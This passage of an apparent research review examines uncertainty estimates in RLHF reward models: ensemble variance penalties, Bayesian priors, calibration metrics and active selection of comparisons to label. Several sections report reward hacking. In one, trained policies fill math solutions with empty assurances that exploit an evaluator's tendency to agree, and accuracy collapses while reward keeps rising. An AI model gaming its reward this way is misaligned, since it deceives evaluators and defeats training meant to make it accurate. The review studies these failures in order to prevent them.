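Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, changed the KL penalty instead of the score. They trained ten reward models on the same data with identical settings and found that the models gave widely varying scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Their method multiplies the KL penalty on each response by the ensemble's variance $s^2$ for that response. For one prompt, the policy maximizes

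$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - b\,s(y)^2 \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $R$ is the ensemble's mean. Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, gives

$$\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)-m}{b\,s(y)^2} - 1\right),$$

where the constant $m$ makes the sum equal one. If a few responses have a very large variance, each falls to about $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability, almost regardless of its estimated reward. The method therefore still works against uncertain responses, although it never subtracts anything from their scores. Banerjee and colleagues give a simpler formula without $m$, which in general is exact only if all responses to a prompt have the same variance.

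Banerjee and colleagues ran a simulation with three possible responses, in which a policy that ignored the variances of the reward estimates had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the starting policy. Taking the variances into account reduced the risk to 0.15%. They then trained 80 language-model policies with each method for each combination of language model and reward model. The true rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less from one training run to the next, but this does not necessarily mean a higher average reward. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may do better when the reward estimates are accurate.

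Their theory assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent across responses, which excludes shared bias. Part of the evaluation has the same limitation. In some runs, a commercial language model supplied an interval of plausible scores, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. These runs cannot detect whether the language model put the interval in the wrong place. For the ensemble of ten, the judge was a separate reward model.

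### A prior that favors few factors

Changing the prior can change the score itself, which may reduce an error that changing the seed does not. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as $r = \theta^\top\Phi$. The vector $\theta$ measures how strongly a response shows each of 1,024 learned factors, and $\Phi$ holds the factors' weights, which are the same for all responses. All of these numbers are non-negative, and each has a Gamma(1, 1) prior, the exponential distribution with mean 1, which favors values near zero. Duan and colleagues approximate the posterior with Weibull distributions, whose parameters they train along with the network.

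They trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 40,000 comparisons and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model reached 64.5%, an ensemble of them 65.2%, and the new model 72.5%. On test pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the new one. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that ensembles do not prevent a preference for length, but here changing the model's assumptions reduced it without any labels for length.

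It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the prior. The ablation keeps the Gamma(1, 1) prior fixed and varies $\eta$, the weight of the term that pulls the approximate posterior toward it. The overall average was highest at $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and lowest at $10^{-6}$, but RewardBench accuracy at $10^{-6}$ was 72.7%, slightly above the main result. Since making the prior ten times weaker did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench, the restriction to non-negative factors may explain much of the gain.

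Because $\eta$ is so small, the spread of the factors for a single response is also not that of an ordinary posterior. In a standard variational objective, the term that pulls a response's factors toward their prior has the same weight as the log-likelihood. If the loss and this term are averages over the same batch, a weight of $10^{-5}$ counts each comparison about 100,000 times when estimating those factors. For the shared weights $\Phi$, the standard weight with 40,000 comparisons would be 1/40,000, so the data count for only 2.5 times as much as they should.

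Duan and colleagues also used their reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B with PPO. The language model's average score on eight benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores, rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, but about two-thirds of the increase came from a single trivia test. GPT-4.1 judged responses to difficult user requests, preferring the trained model in 50% of cases and the original in 22%. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote them. On average, they preferred the trained model in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%. This is rare direct evidence from people, though the sample is small. The comparison with the original model supports the training procedure as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the Bayesian prior.

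### Evaluators from different model families

If ensemble members make similar errors because they share a base model, an obvious remedy is to use different base models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried something close to this in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They asked language models whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. These evaluators were not reward models trained on comparisons and had no posterior. But the problems had known answers, so the experiment did not need a gold reward model.

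When the model evaluated its own solutions during training, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%. When training continued for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The researchers suspect that these phrases exploit a tendency of the evaluator to agree.

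They then averaged the log probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and fixed versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. Averaging logarithms already penalizes disagreement to some extent. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and one gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. The language model got around this penalty by finding patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly. Rentschler and Roberts did not test an explicit penalty for disagreement, but it would have been small wherever the evaluators agreed.

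Including the correct answer in 10% of the evaluators' prompts kept accuracy stable, and including it in 1% largely prevented the collapse. A few known answers helped more than adding three evaluators did, because the answers supplied information about errors the evaluators shared.

### What a gold reward model can show

A gold model makes large experiments practical. Yang and colleagues needed scores for 12.5 million responses, which would take a person about 17,000 hours at five seconds each. The gold model also provides a known true reward to compare with the proxy's score.

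However, an experiment with a gold model measures how well a method recovers the gold model's preferences. If the gold model scores long answers too highly, the experiment treats them as good, and a proxy that learns this bias from the gold model's labels appears more accurate. The gold model was also trained on a finite set of human judgments, so strong optimization may produce responses that it cannot score reliably either. A single gold model also cannot represent groups of people who disagree.

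Training the judge on the same human preferences as the proxies also makes ensembles look better than they are, because the judge shares some of the proxies' errors. In the Gaussian example, suppose the judge's score is the true reward plus the common error with variance 1. An ensemble of five then appears to achieve 95% of the best possible gain but actually achieves 67%. Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence of this effect. Their larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so they also used PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, as a judge. They found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse when PaLM-2 was the judge than when the larger reward model was.

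In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) likewise trained a 13-billion-parameter judge on the same preference data as their proxies. They compared ensembles of four seeds with a model that splits some of its layers into eight specialized copies during training and then merges them into one. The merged model earned higher gold scores than the ensembles in most settings. This shows that conventional ensembles have alternatives, but the judge might share biases with all the methods compared.

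### How much the experiments support pessimism

The table lists what each group varied, what it held fixed, and how it measured success.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Penalty weight, ensemble size, label noise, amount of data, size of reward model | Distribution of starting weights; data and base model within an ensemble | Gold model that supplied the labels |
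| Eisenstein and colleagues | Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, aggregation rule, size of reward model | Preference data and architecture | Larger reward model; PaLM-2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Form and weight of the penalty, use of an ensemble | Type of prior, data, base model | Gold model that supplied the labels |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Use of variance in the KL penalty | Data and settings within the ensemble | Separate reward model; midpoints of intervals |
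| Duan and colleagues | Weight of the prior, base model, amount of data, label noise | Shape of the prior | Benchmarks, GPT-4.1 and two people |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Evaluators, share of known answers | Question put to the evaluators | Correct answers |

Only Duan and colleagues directly varied the strength of an explicit prior, and they measured its effect on the reward model's accuracy, not on a language model trained with that reward model. All the experiments that trained reward models on comparisons kept some form of the Bradley–Terry model. These experiments therefore provide much more evidence about penalties and seeds than about the prior or the assumed choice model.

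The practical case for pessimism is strongest when ensemble members make different errors. Coste and colleagues found that pessimism prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and let them use a much weaker KL penalty in reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* cites similar benefits from reward models that represent epistemic uncertainty and rater disagreement separately. Pessimism can help even if the posterior isn't perfectly calibrated, as long as the penalty falls mainly on overrated responses.

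However, some of the apparent benefit of pessimism comes from averaging. In Fu and Xue's tests, a single reward model chose the more helpful response 44.6% of the time. The mean of four reached 55.0%, the minimum 54.8%, and the mean with a variance penalty 54.6%. These figures measure accuracy on existing comparisons, where caution is less necessary than during training, but they agree with the small differences Eisenstein and colleagues found between rules. An experiment that compares a pessimistic ensemble only with a single model cannot separate the effect of pessimism from that of averaging.

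Relying on pessimism is hardest to justify in long training on human preferences, where raters' habits and the model's assumptions affect every ensemble member alike. The theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that adding members will not fix this, and the collapse with four evaluators shows that even using different base models may not be enough. A variance penalty is still worth using alongside a KL penalty because it addresses errors that vary between members. Addressing shared errors takes outside evidence, such as known answers or new human judgments of the responses that training produces.

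## Experiments on calibration and on choosing what to label

New human judgments can correct errors that every member of an ensemble shares, but labels are expensive, so developers want to collect them where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Uncertainty estimates can guide that choice only if they are higher where the model makes more mistakes. Researchers have tested this by comparing the estimates with held-out human choices, and by using them to choose which comparisons to label.

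### Measuring the quality of an uncertainty estimate

*RewardUQ* tested four methods under one procedure:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model;
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which change the language model itself;
- a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation;
- dropout in a language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in a response's log probability as its reward.

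The base models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout methods need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on three data sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench.

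Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. To measure it, the researchers sort the predicted choice probabilities into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\,\big| ,$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions. If the model predicts 80% for a bin in which raters agree 70% of the time, that bin's error is 0.1. Each pair enters in both orders, so a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an error of exactly zero, although it is useless.

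A second measure, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE), evaluates the interval each method gives a response, which is the estimated reward plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The intervals of two responses imply an upper and a lower bound on the choice probability. EBCE counts only violations of these bounds, such as an observed frequency above the upper bound, so very wide intervals also get a perfect score.

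To reward useful confidence, *RewardUQ* adds a ranking score. A prediction is confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Let $W$ be the share of comparisons the model gets right, $CT$ the share it gets right confidently, and $CF$ the share it gets wrong confidently. The score is

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{CT}{W + 0.2\,(1-W)} - \frac{CF}{(1-W) + 0.2\,W}.$$

Accuracy alone can raise this score. A model with zero-width intervals is confident about everything, and it scores 0.40 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.62 if it is right 90%.

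The overlap test can also indicate uncertainty about a difference in reward that the comparisons have already measured well. Suppose response B from the two-feature example, with features (2, 1), is compared with a response that has features (1, 1). Both rewards depend on the untested feature 2, so with $\lambda = 1$ their standard deviations are 1.09 and 1.02, and intervals of one standard deviation overlap widely. But the responses differ only in feature 1, which raters have judged 100 times, so the standard deviation of the difference in reward is 0.22.

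### Results across base models

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small networks when trained on the UltraFeedback data set. Calibration was similar across methods, with an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04 in all configurations.

The choice of base model affected the results more than the choice of method. Starting from Skywork raised both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, and the two methods that keep the language model frozen improved the most. On the general-purpose Qwen models, those two methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the network.

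Gains in ranking score shrank as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The share of confident errors still fell with size, but more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. The formula also penalizes confident errors more as accuracy improves, so a 5% rate of confident errors lowers the score by 0.14 at 80% accuracy and by 0.18 at 90%. The calibration plots show that small models are also somewhat overconfident when they make strong predictions, so size is not the only cause. The clearest failure at large scale was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the EBCE rose sharply.

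The appendices of *RewardUQ* give little evidence on sensitivity to the prior. The researchers tuned the regularization strengths separately for each base model, and the best values varied widely. For the ensemble of small networks, the best strength for the penalty that pulls the weights toward their random starting values ranged from 0 to 1, the whole range they tried. The linear head's best prior precisions also spanned the whole grid. But the paper doesn't report how the other values scored. The best values may have been far better than the alternatives, or the scores may have been so close that chance decided which came out on top.

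### Why the base model is an assumption

A Gaussian prior on the head's weights implies a prior on reward functions that depends on the base model's features, so changing the base model changes that prior even if $\lambda$ stays the same.

If a different base network returned only the sum of the two features in the example, the responses in each of the 100 comparisons would still differ by one unit, but response B would have a single feature with value 3. Its estimated reward would be 3 with a standard deviation of 0.66, instead of 2 with a standard deviation of 1.09. The uncertainty would be lower with no additional labels because the reward model would apply raters' judgments about feature 1 to feature 2.

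Skywork's training adds information of this kind. It used 26 million comparisons, about 400 times the 62,000 in the smallest training set, but these affect the new reward model through its features rather than as data. The posterior for a linear head on Skywork treats those features as given, so the reported uncertainty does not account for the possibility that the features inherited a bias shared by the earlier comparisons.

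### Calibration after optimization

A benchmark fixes its responses in advance, while optimization searches for responses with high scores. Suppose a reward model is well calibrated except on one response in 1,000, which it confidently overrates. On a benchmark with the same mix, these responses appear in about 0.2% of pairs, so they add at most about 0.002 to the expected calibration error (ECE). A best-of-n search over 10,000 responses would include about ten of them and probably choose one.

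Training can also produce responses that are absent from the benchmark, such as the long lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimization to study the estimates in isolation. Its results can show that an estimate is poor, but good calibration on RewardBench is weak evidence that a pessimistic score will be safe to optimize.

### Three ways to choose the next comparison

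Active learning means using what the model has learned so far to choose which examples to label. For preferences, the procedure usually has four steps. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model predicts the outcome of each possible comparison, a selection rule picks a pair for a rater to compare, and the rater's answer updates the reward model.

One kind of rule looks for disagreement. For each pair, every ensemble member $k$ gives a probability $p_k$ that a rater will choose the first response, and the rule picks the pair with the largest variance of $p_k$. Another kind maximizes the expected information gain,

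$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the $K$ members' predictions. The entropy $H(\bar p)$ measures total uncertainty about the next answer, and the second term subtracts the part that would remain if the reward function were known.

| Members' predictions | Average | Variance | Information gain in bits |
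|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Half 55%, half 45% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Half 99%, half 80% | 89.5% | 0.009 | 0.08 |

A rule that picks the pair closest to 50% cannot distinguish the first three rows. Counting votes would ignore the fourth row, where the members agree on the winner but not on the margin.

Double Thompson sampling selects for good responses as well as informative ones. It draws a reward function from the posterior and picks the response that function scores highest, then repeats the process to pick a second response. If both picks are the same, it draws again. A response enters the comparison only if it is the best under some plausible reward function, so the method uses few labels on clearly bad responses.

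### Ensembles built on one pretrained model

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested these ideas on human judgments of Reddit summaries and found no benefit. They started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a random final layer and a random resample of the comparisons, and then trained the whole network. They used a selection rule to pick the best of 16 random comparisons, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. Neither the variance rule nor a version of Thompson sampling did significantly better than random selection.

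To find out why, they built an artificial rater with exactly known choice probabilities and checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed more on the comparisons the ensemble predicted badly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated on the human data. A reward model's probabilities can therefore be accurate overall even when ensemble disagreement is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong.

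Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues trained networks from scratch and found that choosing what to label by disagreement helped in about three quarters of their robot and game tasks. Later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues with separately pretrained models support this explanation. Gleave and Irving also point out that summarization is a narrow task, in which random selection may be hard to beat.

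Selecting the pairs closest to 50% did not help either. Raters' answers were much noisier on some pairs than on others, and Gleave and Irving think this rule kept choosing pairs on which raters were inconsistent rather than pairs on which the model needed more data.

### Large savings with simulated raters

Dwaracherla and colleagues got a much better result with their ensemble of ten small networks. For each prompt, they generated 100 responses with Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, and chose two for comparison. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the result from 30,000 randomly chosen pairs. The variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining estimates for responses already known to be poor.

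They also tested whether the ensemble separates ignorance from noise, which calibration on single comparisons cannot show. If half the members predict 90% for one pair and half predict 10%, while all members predict 50% for another pair, the average prediction is 50% for both. But if the same question is asked twice, the ensemble gives an 82% probability that the two answers will match for the first pair, and 50% for the second. Scoring joint predictions for repeated questions therefore distinguishes the two cases. The ensemble did far better than a single reward model on this test, although the two predicted single answers about equally well.

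Performance stopped improving at around ten members. The researchers published no results for the prior settings they rejected during tuning, so their ablation does not show how much a badly scaled prior would reduce the savings.

The raters in this experiment were simulated. A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons, scored both responses, and the Bradley–Terry model turned the scores into random choices. The learner assumed the same choice model, so its likelihood had the right form by construction. When the simulator compared the same two responses twice, its choices matched 62% of the time on average, about as often as if it picked one response 75% of the time and the other 25%. The simulator treats all this variation as independent noise, although Dwaracherla and colleagues believe most of it represents differences between people.

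*Efficient Exploration at Scale* applied the variance rule with its ensemble of 100 networks. For each prompt, a language model wrote 16 responses, and the ensemble chose which two to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard procedure that used 200,000. The paper extrapolates the fitted curves to predict a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels.

Uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. The standard procedure collects all its labels on responses from the original language model, while the new one updates both models after every 64 comparisons. A version that made these updates but chose pairs at random also did much better than the standard procedure. The experiment again simulated raters with the Bradley–Terry model.

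The paper's examples show how much the base model contributes before any labels are collected. In one example, the task was to identify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The untrained ensemble gave the lowest priority to comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." and the highest to comparing "positive" with "Neutral". Its networks had random heads, so this sensible choice came from the language model's features and the random prior.

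### Redundant questions in human data

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, reused Gleave and Irving's human judgments. Choosing what to label by information gain alone again did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries, though it helped on news articles, a kind of text not in the training data.

They attribute the result to redundancy. Because raters work in parallel, the learner has to choose a whole batch of comparisons before seeing any answers. If it scores each comparison separately, it may fill the batch with near-copies of the same question. In the example where half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, one answer provides 0.53 bits of information, but a second answer to the same question adds only 0.21. In the experiment, only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were distinct.

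Their remedy adds a bonus for prompts that lie far from those already chosen, measured in the language model's feature space. This reduced the number of labels needed by 33% on the Reddit data and by 68% on the news data. On the Reddit data, the savings were about the same with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. The bonus works without any preference labels, so it can spread out the chosen prompts even where the ensemble wrongly agrees. But it depends on the base model's features in another way, because nonsensical prompts scattered across the feature space would look novel and be chosen for labeling.

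### Recent comparisons with random selection

Later experiments suggest that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on what the labels are for. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 language models, used an ensemble to select pairs, and had another language model judge them. They then used the comparisons to train a new reward model and, separately, a language model with DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model.

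| Selection rule | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Largest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest optimistic gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random selection here. It tended to pair two strong responses, but DPO learned more from pairs with a clear difference in quality. The reversed version pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another. The last rule picks the pair whose quality gap could plausibly be largest. With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better language models than 60,000 randomly selected ones.

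Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that picks the pair of responses with the largest gap in estimated reward and ignores uncertainty, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from uncertainty. Asking the judge to score all 30 responses and pairing the best with the worst gave gains of 0.111 and 0.318 without an uncertainty estimate, though it required much more labeling.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that selecting which pairs of responses to label gave no reliable improvement over random pairs when language models of up to 7 billion parameters learned by DPO from their own responses. Selection also made each round of training about 20 times slower, though in one fragile setting it prevented some training runs from collapsing. They think pretraining leaves little for careful selection to add. However, their selection rule uses the variability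 of the language model's responses and the estimated difference in reward, not a posterior over rewards, so we can learn little about epistemic uncertainty from the result.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* combines Thompson sampling with the variance rule. It picks the best response under a posterior draw, then picks another to compare it with, using a weighted mix of predicted strength and uncertainty about the outcome. On a standard two-dimensional optimization problem, the method needed the fewest comparisons over 38 runs when the weights were equal. This ablation varies how the method uses uncertainty but does not vary the prior that produces it.

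Other researchers have tried to make the posterior faster to update or the selection rule easier to analyze. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, update the posterior after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian to a changing estimate. They restrict it to a small subspace of the network's weights, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about weight changes outside that subspace. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee, adapted to the problem's difficulty, on the number of labels. In their statistical review, Liu and colleagues caution that many selection rules rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate these approximations are for deep networks.

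### Whether new labels correct a wrong prior

Exploration arguably tolerates a wrong prior better than conservatism does. In the two-feature example, the weight of feature 2 has a standard deviation of 1 at $\lambda = 1$ and 3.2 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Feature 2 is the most uncertain part of the model under either prior, so an exploring system requests labels that test it. If raters are evenly split, 100 comparisons reduce the standard deviation to 0.196 and 0.200 respectively, and the choice of prior hardly matters. A conservative system with $\lambda = 0.1$ avoids response B instead. If developers label only the responses that the system favors, feature 2 is never tested and the choice of prior still matters.

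Exploration is also less sensitive to the overall scale of the uncertainty. Halving every standard deviation can change which response has the highest pessimistic score, but it barely changes how the variance rule ranks pairs when the posterior is narrow.

The argument is weaker when the prior is too narrow. Such a prior can keep the system from collecting the labels that would correct it, whereas one that is too wide wastes labels. Suppose the modeler gives the weight of feature 2 a prior standard deviation of 0.05, and the system always asks about the weight with the largest standard deviation. After 100 comparisons, the weight of feature 1 has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the system keeps asking about feature 1. It would take about 1,900 more comparisons before the system first asked about feature 2.

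New labels also cannot correct a wrong choice model. In the earlier example with 10% random answers, the true weight is 1, but the estimate is 0.89 from pairs that differ by one unit and 0.66 from pairs that differ by four. Suppose the learner can choose between the two kinds of pair. Once its posterior is fairly narrow, the variance rule selects one-unit pairs if the current estimate is above about 0.69 and four-unit pairs if it is below. The estimate therefore tends toward 0.89 if it starts high and toward 0.66 if it starts low. The prior influences where the estimate starts, so it can affect which wrong answer the learner reaches, even with unlimited labels.

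Ensemble members that share a mistaken assumption can make the variance rule miss the most useful comparison. In the earlier example about summaries, every member assumes that more detail is always better, but the true reward peaks at two units and then falls. For a summary with eight units of detail against one with none, all members predict that raters will almost certainly choose the longer one, and the standard deviation of the predicted probability is only 0.001. For one unit against none, it is 0.011, so the variance rule selects that familiar comparison again. Double Thompson sampling would select the eight-unit summary, because every member scores it highest. A few rejections by raters would then show that something is wrong, but correcting the reward model would still require one that can represent a peak.

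The opposite mistake is to treat disagreement between raters as ignorance. If a system trains each ensemble member on labels from different raters, the members' predictions for a contested response may continue to differ however many labels arrive, and the variance rule would keep selecting that response for labeling. By contrast, with a single shared reward function, exploration stops after an even split in the labels, even if the raters belong to two firm camps.
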